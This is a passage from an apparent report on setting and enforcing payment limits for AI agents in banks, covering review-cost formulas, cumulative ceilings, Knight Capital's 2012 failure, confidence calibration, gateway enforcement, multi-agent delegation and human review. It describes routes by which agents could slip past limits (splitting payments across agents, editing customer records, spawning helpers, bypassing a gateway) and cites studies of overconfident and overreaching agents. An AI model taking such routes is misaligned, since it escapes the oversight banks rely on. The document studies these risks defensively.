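| Internal audit | No | No; may recommend it | No; may urge it | No; reviews those granted |

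## Setting the first limits for one agent

The head of card disputes has to propose a limit for an agent that pays refunds, and the risk function has to decide whether to accept it. Both need a way to work out what the number should be. They can start by deciding which of the agent's actions need a numerical limit.

### Sorting the actions

JPMorgan's letter to the FSB suggests that escalation boundaries should account for an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and external impact. The letter does not define these terms or explain how to combine them, so a bank has to turn them into questions it can answer:

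- *Consequence.* How much could one wrong action cost the bank or the customer?
- *Reversibility.* Can the bank undo the action, and would the customer then be no worse off?
- *Sensitivity.* Does the action involve private information, or a customer who is easy to harm?
- *External impact.* Will anyone outside the bank rely on it?

The answers determine whether the agent is forbidden to take an action, needs approval for it, or may take it alone up to a ceiling. The refund agent's actions might be sorted like this.

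| Action | Consequence | Reversibility | Sensitivity | External impact | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer for a receipt | A short delay | Easy to correct | Low | Customer gets a message | Free, with a cap on messages |
| Credit a refund to the customer's existing account | The amount paid | Partial | Low | Customer may spend the money | Free within a ceiling |
| Refuse a claim | The amount claimed, and perhaps hardship | Only if the customer complains | Varies | Customer may abandon a valid claim | Approval required |
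| Decide a claim that mentions identity theft | Further fraud | Partial | High | Other banks may be involved | Approval required |
| Send a refund to a new account | The amount paid | Poor | High | Money leaves the bank | Forbidden |
| Close an account | Customer loses access to money | Slow | High | Bills go unpaid | Forbidden |

Averaging the four answers would be a mistake, because mild answers can hide a serious one. Refusing a $40 claim looks mild on most of the questions, and the bank can reverse it on paper, but it will do so only if the customer comes back to argue. The bank should let the agent take an action alone only if it can put a price on one mistake and could afford many before anybody noticed. If the harm is hard to price, or falls mainly on the customer, a person should approve the action. The bank can forbid whatever the law or the board rules out, along with anything the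 agent doesn't ordinarily need to do.

Forbidding an action is safer than requiring approval for it. An agent that may close accounts with approval needs access to the function that closes them, and a fault in the approval step could let the agent use it without approval. If the action is forbidden, the bank doesn't need to build that access. However, a few customers wait longer, such as someone whose old account no longer exists and who needs a refund sent elsewhere.

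The table also treats each action separately, which can miss a dangerous combination. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of a user who may draft a payment instruction and may approve a payment, but may not do both in one workflow. Similarly, if the refund agent could also update customer records, it could get around its own ban by changing the registered account and then paying a refund to it. The bank has to forbid that combination or keep the agent out of customer records.

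### The amount above which review pays

The bank now needs a ceiling on the refunds the agent may issue without review. It can calculate a candidate from the earlier inequality, under which review is worthwhile if it prevents more loss than it costs.

Suppose the agent proposes a refund of amount *A*. Let *p* be the chance that the refund is wrong and *d* the share of wrong refunds that a reviewer would catch. If nobody catches it, the bank can still recover a share *r* of the money afterwards, so the loss is *A*(1 − *r*). On average, then, a review saves *p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *A*. It costs *c*. The two are equal at

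*A*\* = *c* / (*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*)).

Below *A*\*, the review costs more than it saves.

If a review costs $6, the error rate is 0.5%, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and the bank recovers half of what it wrongly pays, the denominator is 0.005 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.002. A review therefore saves an average of 0.2 cents per dollar of refund, and *A*\* is $6 / 0.002 = $3,000. The $6 review would save an average of 60 cents on a $300 refund and $20 on a $10,000 refund.

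| Change from the starting values | *A*\* |
|---|---|
| None | $3,000 |
| The bank recovers nothing | $1,500 |
| The agent's error rate halves to 0.25% | $6,000 |
| A review costs $12 | $6,000 |
| Reviewers catch only 20% of errors | $12,000 |

The last row is troubling because the amount the agent may pay alone quadruples when the bank discovers that its reviewers miss most errors. The arithmetic is right, but the formula only determines whether this particular review is worth $6, and a review that catches few errors is worth little. The agent is no safer, and an unreviewed $12,000 refund still carries an expected loss of $30. The sensible responses are to repair the review, replace it with another control, or stop the agent from paying such amounts. A bank could avoid this problem by calculating *A*\* with the catch rate it expects of competent reviewers and treating any shortfall as a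 fault to fix.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a more general version of the formula above for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Reviewing a field has a lower expected loss than accepting it unreviewed when the chance that the field is correct is below 1 − *r*ₕ − *c*/*L*, where *L* is the loss from an error and *r*ₕ is the chance that an error remains after review. If reviewers introduce no new errors, *r*ₕ is *p*(1 − *d*), and with *L* = *A*(1 − *r*) the condition reduces to the formula above.

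But reviewers make mistakes, and *r*ₕ can include them. Suppose they turn one correct decision in a thousand into an error, and each of these errors costs as much as one of the agent's. *A*\* then rises from $3,000 to about $4,000. If they do this to four in a thousand, they add almost as many errors as they remove, and no realistic refund is large enough to justify review.

The other inputs can change once the bank acts on the result. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewer time as a shared resource. Each minute spent on one draft makes the other cases in the queue wait, so the true value of *c* rises as the queue lengthens. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers become less reliable as escalations accumulate, so *d* depends on the threshold. A bank that cut its threshold from $3,000 to $300 out of caution might send its staff so many small refunds that they missed more of the large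 ones. A bank should at least work out how many cases a proposed threshold would send to its staff and how many they can read properly.

### Why $3,000 is not yet a limit

For a new agent, the formula's inputs are mostly guesses. Suppose the bank believes that *p* is between 0.25% and 1%, *d* between 0.4 and 0.8, and *r* between 0.3 and 0.7. The least favourable combination of these values gives a threshold of about $1,070, and the most favourable gives about $20,000. Better measurement would narrow this range, but on launch day the bank cannot use the formula to tell a cautious limit from a reckless one.

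The 0.5% error rate is also an average over all refunds, most of them small, whereas the threshold depends on the error rate for refunds near $3,000. Fraudsters prefer large refunds and move the money quickly once they get one. If the error rate above $1,000 were 2%, *A*\* for those refunds would be $750 even with no change in recovery, so a person should review all of them.

The formula also gives almost no weight to rare, large losses. Suppose the agent makes 2,400 payments a day, averaging $250, and once in ten years a fault makes every payment wrong for a full day. The bank pays out $600,000 and recovers half. Spread over ten years of payments, the $300,000 loss comes to about 3.4 cents per payment, which would barely change the threshold. But the loss from that one day would exceed the $200,000 a year the committee allotted to this agent.

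Treating each refund separately ignores that one error can cause others. The refund agent might misread a claim, mark an honest merchant as fraudulent, and then rely on its own note in the next hundred claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simple cost model by making the expected harm per unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the paper's example, an agent whose expected harm, before accounting for spread, is about a third of the cost of review should do 78% of its actions without review. When that harm is 80% of the cost of review, the share drops to 8%. Both percentages depend on how fast errors spread, which a bank launching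 a new agent is unlikely to know.

An average error rate can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose customers who write in a second language make a tenth of the claims, and the agent wrongly pays 2.5% of theirs, compared with about 0.28% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 0.5%. If the bank applied the formula to each group separately, the threshold would be $600 for the first group and $5,400 for the others, and far more of the first group's valid claims would go into a queue. The calculation also leaves out wrongful refusals, because the bank keeps the money. Aldridge and Krawciw, whose fraud simulation hid a doubling of wrongful declines in one group, would require firms to document the cost of each kind of error and compare wrongful declines between customer groups before launching a fraud agent and each time they retrain it. A refund agent needs the same comparison for refusals.

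Legal duties do not belong in the formula. A bank that owes a customer an explanation must give it, even if the explanation costs more than the refund. This is a reason to separate legally required actions from the rest before using the formula, so that it applies only to actions the bank may decide by weighing costs.

### Ceilings that ignore the agent's confidence

The per-action and cumulative ceilings would hold even if every estimate above were wrong. Aldridge and Krawciw write the per-action ceiling as *v*(*a*) ≤ κ, where *v*(*a*) is the size of an action. Their cumulative ceiling, *K*, covers a rolling period. For actions without a price, such as suspending an account, they would have the firm score the action on its own severity scale. They also want a lower κ for agents that act with less supervision or whose actions are harder to undo.

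Neither limit depends on the agent's confidence. Aldridge and Krawciw leave it out because an agent may confidently read an ambiguous message as permission for something the customer never intended. A confidence test would allow that action, but a ceiling would still cap the damage.

Suppose the bank adopted the formula's $3,000 as its per-action ceiling. The agent makes 100 payments an hour, averaging $250 each, and a fault goes undetected for two hours. If every payment in those two hours is wrong, the bank has put 100 × 2 × $250 = $50,000 at risk, a quarter of the agent's annual allotment, even though no payment exceeded the per-action ceiling.

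A worse fault might make the agent send the largest allowed payment every time. With only the per-action ceiling, it could pay out 200 × $3,000 = $600,000 in those two hours. A cumulative ceiling of $30,000 in any hour, which leaves some room above the usual $25,000, would reduce that maximum to $60,000.

The period has to roll. If the count restarted on the hour, the agent could pay $30,000 at 2:59 and another $30,000 at 3:00.

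The cumulative ceiling doesn't reduce the original $50,000 loss, though. That fault sends ordinary amounts at the ordinary pace to the wrong people, so the total looks normal. The bank can reduce this loss by finding faults sooner or by lowering the amount the agent may pay alone. With a per-action ceiling of $150 and an average payment of $60, $12,000 would be at risk over the same two hours, even at 100 payments an hour.

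So the first per-action ceiling should be the lowest of three amounts: what the formula gives, the largest refund the test cases cover well, and the largest refund that would keep losses from an undetected fault within the agent's allotment. In the earlier example, the risk function found few test cases above $150, so the ceiling is $150, even though the formula gives $3,000.

The formula still shows how much this caution costs. Reviewing a $500 refund costs $6 and saves about $1. If the bank has 1,000 refunds a week between $150 and $3,000, averaging $500, it spends roughly $5,000 a week more on reviews than they save because it doesn't know whether the agent can handle those refunds. That expense is a good reason to collect evidence about them before raising the ceiling, but a poor reason to raise it first.

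### Knight Capital's missing aggregate limit

Knight Capital's 2012 loss, described earlier, shows what can happen when a firm has no working limit on the total. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones for the market. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new code triggered a disused function on that server. The function could no longer count the shares Knight had already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders after customers' requests were complete.

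Knight had a control that limited the price of individual orders, but it did not apply to the 212 orders involved, and a price limit would not have counted the total anyway. Some trading groups had position limits, but these excluded orders that Knight had sent and not yet filled. No firm-wide capital threshold was connected to a control that could stop an order.

Knight relied on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw a large position building in the account with the $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, counting purchases and sales together. That averages nearly $2.5 million a second, too fast for anyone to enforce a $2 million limit by watching, even with a perfect screen.

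Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the faulty function too. A firm cannot count on diagnosing a fault while the software is still acting, so the aggregate limit has to work before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It responded with fixes for that particular system. The main advantage of an aggregate limit over such fixes is that it covers faults nobody has thought of.

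An agent that pays refunds will lose money more slowly than Knight did, but its mistakes may be harder to spot. Knight's positions were visible within minutes, while a wrongly paid refund looks like any other until someone checks the claim.

### Requiring more certainty for larger actions

A flat ceiling of $150 applies equally to clear and muddled claims. Armesto and Kolb propose a more flexible limit called the delegation envelope, which is the set of actions a firm has authorised in advance. An action is inside the envelope if the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, used a permitted method and stayed within its authority. Software often has to estimate whether these four conditions hold, so an agent may act only if the probability that all of them hold reaches a required level. That level never falls as the action becomes more severe.

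The paper's example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Within those limits it may hold a seat, which it can release, but not buy a ticket. The paper is conceptual and does not test whether envelopes work. It also leaves open how steeply the required certainty should rise.

The costs of review and error suggest an answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent with accurate confidence should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. Allowing for errors that reviewers miss and money that the bank recovers, the required certainty for a refund is 1 − *c* / (*d* × (1 − *r*) × *A*). With the earlier values:

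| Refund | Certainty required to pay without review |
|---|---|
| $15 | None |
| $60 | 75% |
| $150 | 90% |
| $600 | 97.5% |
| $3,000 | 99.5% |

The last row matches the earlier result, since an agent with a 0.5% error rate is right 99.5% of the time. Someone could exploit the first row by filing many $15 claims, so the bank would also need a minimum level of certainty.

With such a schedule, the agent could pay an obvious $600 claim and refer a doubtful $150 one to a person. This is more efficient than a flat dollar limit, provided the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% certainty.

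Agents often fall well short of this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting for a confidence score, and all three produced scores consistently higher than the actual success rate. The scores were still useful for ranking cases by how doubtful they were, but a bank would have to correct them against real outcomes before reading them as probabilities.

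In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple prediction based on how many steps they had taken. Averaging over the whole task also hid overconfidence that appeared only towards the end, when an agent handling a dispute would normally pay.

Miscalibration costs more on larger claims. Suppose the refund agent reports 99.5% certainty on a set of $3,000 claims but is right on only 97% of them. The schedule lets it pay them all without review. A $6 review of each claim would have saved an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $36.

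How readily a model escalates is separate from how accurately it estimates its own reliability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that included loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked them whether to act or escalate. They estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, while two other models would escalate more than half their cases even at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

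GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on content moderation. Stating in the prompt how serious an error would be barely helped a small Qwen model unless the researchers also turned on extended reasoning, and even then it made the right choice only 79% of the time. These are mostly small models, now well behind the best, and newer ones may estimate their own accuracy better. A bank would still have to measure its own model and repeat the measurement after each update, since an update could change how readily the agent escalates without changing how often it is right.

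When a bank sets an agent's first limit, it is safest to use the agent's confidence score only to restrict what it may do alone. With a $150 limit, the bank can send a $60 refund to a person for review if the score is low, but should not let the agent pay more than $150 because the score is high. The bank then benefits from whatever information the score contains, and an inflated score cannot increase the agent's authority.

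### From a written limit to an enforced one

A bank could set a $150 payment limit in its policy and repeat it in the agent's instructions, and the agent might still pay $1,500. To enforce the limit, the bank has to check each payment in a system separate from the agent before the money moves.

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, describe a way to do this. The agent has no standing power to pay. Adapted to a refund, the process would run as follows:

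1. The agent submits a structured request that gives the amount, the recipient and the payment method.
2. Separate software, with no AI model in it, checks the request against the agent's current authority, the policy in force and any approval required.
3. If the request passes, this software issues a single-use authorisation tied to those exact details and to an expiry time.
4. The payment system checks that the payment matches the authorisation, and then cancels the authorisation so that nobody can use it twice.

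If someone tricks the agent into changing the recipient after the check, the details no longer match and the payment fails.

Gong and colleagues tested three designs against 36 invented attacks, such as excessive amounts, swapped recipients, missing approvals and repeated payments. When the agent was connected directly to the payment system, all 36 attacks got through. With common checks in the layer that runs the agent, 20 got through, and with the separate control software, none did. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate requests.

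The comparison did not use a live language model, and the researchers wrote the attacks and the weaker designs themselves. They note that a rate of exactly zero is expected when a check is mandatory. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

Firms can buy some of the software that enforces these limits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks them outside the agent's code. One example in AWS's *policy integration* guide permits only transfers below $10,000, and another is meant to reject a $750 refund. Staff can write a rule in ordinary English, which the software turns into code. Someone should check the translation, because a rule allowing "up to $150" would wrongly exclude exactly $150 if it were translated as "less than $150".

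The $10,000 ceiling in the example applies to each action separately, so on its own it would permit any number of $9,999 transfers. A cumulative ceiling needs rules that apply to an agent's actions over time. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), a repost of an AWS text, describes newer rules of this kind. It is a supplier's account of its own product and gives no failure rates.

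A gateway also controls only what passes through it. AWS describes its enforcement as covering tool traffic routed through the gateway, so an agent that holds a password for the payment system could go around it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) states the conditions for a guarantee more fully: a correct checkpoint on every path the agent can act through, secret keys that nobody has stolen, and an executed action identical to the one checked. The paper leaves the amounts at which a person should step in for later work, to be set according to risk appetite. If someone types $15,000 instead of $150, the software will enforce the wrong limit just as reliably.

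Before launch, someone outside the development team should try to break the limits in the running system. They could request refunds of $150.00 and $150.01, send one to a new account, and look for a password that bypasses the gateway. They should also submit many refunds at once when the running total is just below the cumulative ceiling. If the system adds a refund to the total only after paying it, several requests can each pass the check and together exceed the ceiling. Knight's position limits had a similar gap, because they left out orders still waiting in the market. The bank can close this gap in its own limits by counting each refund as soon as the system authorises it, and subtracting it if the payment fails.

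## Limits when a firm runs many agents

Suppose a bank runs 40 agents that pay customers refunds, goodwill credits and small insurance claims. Each agent can pay out up to $25,000 a day in total before a person steps in. But if all 40 use the same supplier's model, and one update makes them all pay the wrong people, the bank can lose $1 million in a day without any agent exceeding its limit.

If each agent has a 0.1% daily chance of a fault that uses up its whole ceiling, the expected loss is 40 × 0.001 × $25,000 = $1,000 a day, whether the agents fail separately or together. But the loss on a day with a fault is usually $25,000 if they fail separately and $1 million if they all fail together.

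| | Agents fail independently | Agents all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Standard deviation | About $5,000 | About $32,000 |
| Days with any loss | 1 in 26 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A day that costs $75,000 or more | Once in about 285 years | Once in about 3 years |
| A day that costs $1 million | Practically never | Once in about 3 years |

Agents that fail together go years without a loss before the day they all fail, while independent agents lose $25,000 every few weeks. A bank that judged its limits by recent losses would probably make the mistake of raising them for the agents that fail together.

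For cases between these extremes, reliability engineers use a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that affect all its copies at once. If a tenth of each agent's faults came from the shared model, and each of those hit all 40 agents, the $1 million day would come about once in 27 years. This still overstates the danger if the agents do different jobs, since an update that garbles airline names might not affect insurance claims. But agents share more than the model, and Hsu and colleagues point out that a compromised tool or an overly broad credential template could put the same fault into every agent built from it.

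### One ceiling for all agents on a model

Aldridge and Krawciw recommend monitoring the cumulative ceiling across all customer-facing agents that share a model supplier or the software that carries out their actions. They do not say how large this ceiling should be. It can be well below the sum of the individual ceilings, because the agents are rarely all busy on the same day.

Suppose each of 40 agents pays out an average of $8,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $4,000. Their combined average is $320,000. If their daily payouts are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √40 × $4,000, or about $25,000. A joint ceiling of $400,000 is about three standard deviations above the average, so it would seldom interrupt normal work. It would also cut the largest possible loss by 60%, from $1 million to $400,000.

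But the agents' busy days often coincide, because a storm or an airline's bankruptcy brings claims to many of them at once. The joint ceiling is therefore most likely to stop payments when customers need them most. The bank needs staff ready for those days, or a quick way to approve a temporary exception. It also has to keep the individual ceilings. Without them, one faulty agent could use up the whole $400,000 and leave the other 39 unable to pay anyone.

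To enforce a joint ceiling, the bank has to know which model each agent uses. This is hard because a product from an outside software company may run on the same model as the bank's own agents. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms log the supplier's model identifier and version each time an agent calls the model. The bank could then group its agents by the model they run on.

The bank could also move agents to a new version in stages. If four agents switch first, a bad update can cost at most $100,000 a day until the bank moves the rest. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version available and the fault shows up quickly. Wrongly paid refunds may take longer to notice.

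Dividing the agents equally between two suppliers would halve the $1 million, but the firm would have to test everything on two models. Many firms already have more than one supplier. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. A firm that uses each model for a different job has spread its risk somewhat, but it may still be unable to move an agent from one supplier to another in an emergency.

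### What one agent may hand to another

Individual limits can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $150 without approval and receives a claim for $280. It pays $150, then asks the goodwill agent, which has the same limit, to credit the other $130. Both agents stay within their limits, but the bank pays $280 without anyone reviewing it.

Letting agents create other agents is riskier still. If an agent with a $25,000 daily ceiling creates three helpers with the same ceiling, the four of them can pay out $100,000 a day. If each helper creates three more, the 13 agents can pay out $325,000 a day.

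Hsu and colleagues therefore propose that a firm with several connected agents record who may delegate what and how credentials pass between them. The firm would also test the system as a whole, because a chain of agents can do things that none of them can do alone. For example, one agent might retrieve account data, another use the data to prepare a transaction, and a third submit the transaction. They also suggest controls between agents, including checking messages, keeping credentials separate and limiting how far a failure can spread.

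Hsu and colleagues leave the details to the firm. For agents that pay money, a bank might adopt these rules:

- An agent can pass on only authority that it already has, and only for the case it is handling.
- All payments on one case count toward one per-action ceiling, whichever agents make them.
- Anything a second agent pays on request also counts toward the first agent's daily ceiling.
- An agent that receives delegated work cannot delegate it again.
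- Only a person can create an agent with its own ceiling.

Under the second rule, the $280 claim would go to a person. The payment system would need to match payments by case, because the agents might describe the same claim differently.

### A ceiling on the platform

Some banks will have far more than 40 agents. Staff at firms such as BNY and Stripe build their own agents on a shared internal platform, and Stripe's platform connects to more than a thousand tools and skills. Employees can create or change an agent faster than a committee can review it. Hsu and colleagues argue that separate Profiles, even taken together, would not describe the whole system, and that a single ordinary Profile for the platform would be too broad to be informative.

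They propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built on the platform can do. It makes a claim about every session, meaning every occasion on which the platform runs an agent:

- The agent's autonomy stays at or below a stated tier unless it passes a stated approval gate.
- Actions outside a stated set are unavailable in the software, rather than merely against policy.
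- The agent cannot reach data outside the context it has authority to use.

The claim that "no session can move money" covers every session, so one session that moves $5 disproves it, whereas one wrong refund does not disprove the claim that "the refund agent is right 99.5% of the time." The $5 hardly matters, but moving it proves that the barrier has a gap, which other agents might also get through.

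Testing alone can't establish such a claim. If a bank ran 10,000 random test sessions without a breach, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. On a platform with 100,000 sessions a day, that would allow 30 breaches daily. Hsu and colleagues therefore rest the claim mainly on how the firm builds the platform, and use hostile tests to look for counterexamples. The platform must have six properties:

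1. Software enforces the highest autonomy tier.
2. Agents can use only tools from a closed, versioned registry with admission standards.
3. The platform works out what each session may do and keeps a record that nobody can alter.
4. Technical barriers separate each session's data.
5. The firm keeps version control over the technical parts.
6. The firm can trace which agents depend on which parts.

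An agent on the platform still has its own Profile, which cites the Baseline Profile and includes the platform's controls among its own. If the platform's claim fails, every Profile that cites it becomes void. This rule is strict but logical, because if a loan agent relied on the platform to keep it from moving money, the firm no longer has evidence that the agent can't do so, even if it never has.

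Inheritance also saves work. An outside assessor can verify the shared controls once, at the platform level, instead of separately for each agent built on it. Software can then generate most of the individual Level 1 Profiles from the platform's records, which would ease the cost problem described earlier.

However, the rule may create a bad incentive. If one breach voids the Profiles of several hundred agents, managers will want to call the breach minor, or to set a ceiling so loose that nothing can breach it. Tracing dependencies helps with an ordinary tool update, which should affect only the agents that use the tool, but it doesn't help when the ceiling itself fails. A bank should decide in advance which agents to stop in that case. It would probably immediately suspend agents that can move money, and let some low-risk agents continue if a named manager accepts the risk in writing.

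The Baseline Profile covers only containment, and its three claims don't include a limit on total payments. Forty agents could all comply with the profile and together still lose $1 million, so the bank also needs the joint payment ceiling.

### When other firms' agents act alike

A bank can add up its own agents' payments, but it can't add up those of other firms that use the same models and data. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate the danger with a simulation of two trading agents. Each agent's return in a period is

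*r*ᵢ = *μ* + *βF* + √(1 − *β*²) *ε*ᵢ,

where *μ* is the average return, *F* is a signal that both agents follow, such as a news feed, and *ε*ᵢ is the agent's own luck. The larger *β* is, the more the agents depend on the shared signal, and the correlation between their returns is *β*². The simulation counts any negative return as a drawdown.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent loses | 60% | 85% |
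| Correlation between the two | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Chance that both lose, if they were independent | 36% | 72% |
| Chance that both lose, in the simulation | 39.2% | 79.3% |

The data are synthetic. Aldridge and Krawciw chose 39.2% and 79.3% as targets, then solved for the values of *μ* and *β* that would produce them, so the rise is not a finding about real markets. The third row, which follows from their assumptions, shows that about 36 points of the 40-point rise would occur even if the agents had nothing in common, because they assume that each agent loses more often under stress.

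Correlation matters much more for rare losses. If two agents each have a 1% chance of a ruinous day, the chance that both have one on the same day is 0.01% if they are independent and 1% if their ruinous days always coincide. The simulation also leaves out how one firm's selling can push down prices for the others. That happened in August 2007, when forced sales by one or more large quantitative funds spread losses to similar funds that had no formal connection to them. The episode is better evidence of the danger than the simulation, although it predates AI agents.

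The Bank of England has a similar concern. Breeden (2026) warned in *Agents of change* that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee added that agents could make deposits and investments move faster, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent worked as intended. For instance, thousands of agents might each sensibly move a customer's savings out of a bank rumoured to be in trouble, and together cause a run on it.

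This risk still lies mostly in the future. The committee thinks firms make only limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of full-survey respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

It is also uncertain how alike the agents would be. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models trading in experimental markets kept prices near the asset's fundamental value and were less prone to bubbles than people, but their strategies also varied less. Agents that traded this way would make markets calmer in ordinary times but leave fewer buyers if their shared judgement turned out to be wrong.

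### Limiting a risk that the firm can't see

Aldridge and Krawciw acknowledge that a firm cannot observe *β*, because it depends on how many other institutions follow the same signal. The firm can still set a limit by assuming that others will sell when it does. Suppose a fund's agent holds $60 million of a bond that trades $100 million a day, and the fund thinks it can sell a tenth of that volume each day without moving the price much. Selling everything would take six days. If five other funds with equal holdings had to sell at the same time and share that tenth, it would take 36 days. To sell everything in six days even then, the fund would have to limit the agent's holding to $10 million.

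Few managers would accept such a large cut because of competitors that may not exist. The fund would earn less in calm markets than rivals that took more risk, and its caution would partly benefit other firms, which would face one fewer forced seller. So even a firm that guessed the crowding correctly would tend to set its limit too high.

A rule that makes an agent sell after a 5% loss may protect one fund, but if a hundred funds have the same rule, each round of selling can trigger the next. Portfolio insurance programs, which sold stock futures as prices fell, added to the October 1987 crash in this way. It is usually safer to stop the agent from adding to its position and require it to ask a person whether to sell.

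Supervisors can see some shared dependencies that a single firm can't. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms reported and 73% of the cloud providers. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms also disclose the outside news feeds and models their agents depend on. They propose the same for fraud detection, where many banks use pooled data or the same few scoring companies. One bad update could make all of those banks decline the same honest customers. Disclosure is more practical in fraud detection because each bank has a contract with the shared source and can estimate how much weight its agent gives that source.

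A supervisor still can't tell from a list of suppliers whether the agents make the same mistakes. Giving several banks the same 500 invented disputes, as suggested earlier, could help. If two banks' agents each got 1% of them wrong independently, each would make five errors, and they would have 0.05 errors in common on average. If they had three in common, the supervisor would have reason to suspect a common cause, though it would first need to check whether people also found those three disputes hard.

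Markets are harder to test this way because each agent's trades change the prices that the others see. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are therefore building a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. They aim to find out what makes the models act alike, whether the models amplify stress and which interventions help. Breeden suggests that such work could explore market-wide kill switches, which no single firm could operate.

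Supervisors could also pass some of this information back to firms without naming anyone. If a bank learned that most of its competitors' payment agents ran on the same model as its own, it could lower its joint ceiling or keep enough trained staff to handle payments without that model. Relying on temporary staff hired after a failure would be unwise, since the other banks would be trying to hire them too.

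## Whether human approval works as a check

Nearly every limit described so far relies on a person. Refunds above $150 and refusals wait for a reviewer, and employees have to clear the queue when a joint ceiling stops 40 agents. These arrangements protect the bank only if reviewers notice mistakes, and several recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

### A reviewer's day

In the earlier example, checking 10,000 disputes a day at three minutes each would take 500 hours, which would require about 71 reviewers working seven hours each. If the bank hired only 30 reviewers, they would have about 76 seconds per case.

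With 71 reviewers, each sees about 141 cases a day. If the agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a reviewer comes across a mistake roughly every day and a half and should approve nearly everything else. It is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A reviewer who approves cases without really checking them is rubber-stamping.

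Researchers documented automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, long before AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 study in which people using an automated flight aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the EU AI Act names. However, the Act only asks developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and awareness does not give a reviewer with 141 cases to finish by the evening more time for each one.

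### What happens when people check AI decisions

In the largest of the recent experiments on lending, professionals often ignored the AI, even when it was right. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men.

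The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. The discriminatory model still influenced them, because they slightly favoured women without AI and favoured men with that model. A bank that adds human review to remove a lending model's bias could therefore keep some of the bias and lose some of the accuracy.

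The setting was artificial, since the "borrowers" were volunteers in a game with small sums. The models also gave grades without the fluent explanations that an agent can write, so reviewers of an agent's work may be more trusting.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people, none of them software professionals, oversee a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action, and they let through 40% of the seven overreaching ones. About a third of the group let the assistant read recent bank transactions, and a similar share let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

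The 40% figure is somewhat harsh because one of the seven actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people would welcome. Excluding that call lowers it to 32%.

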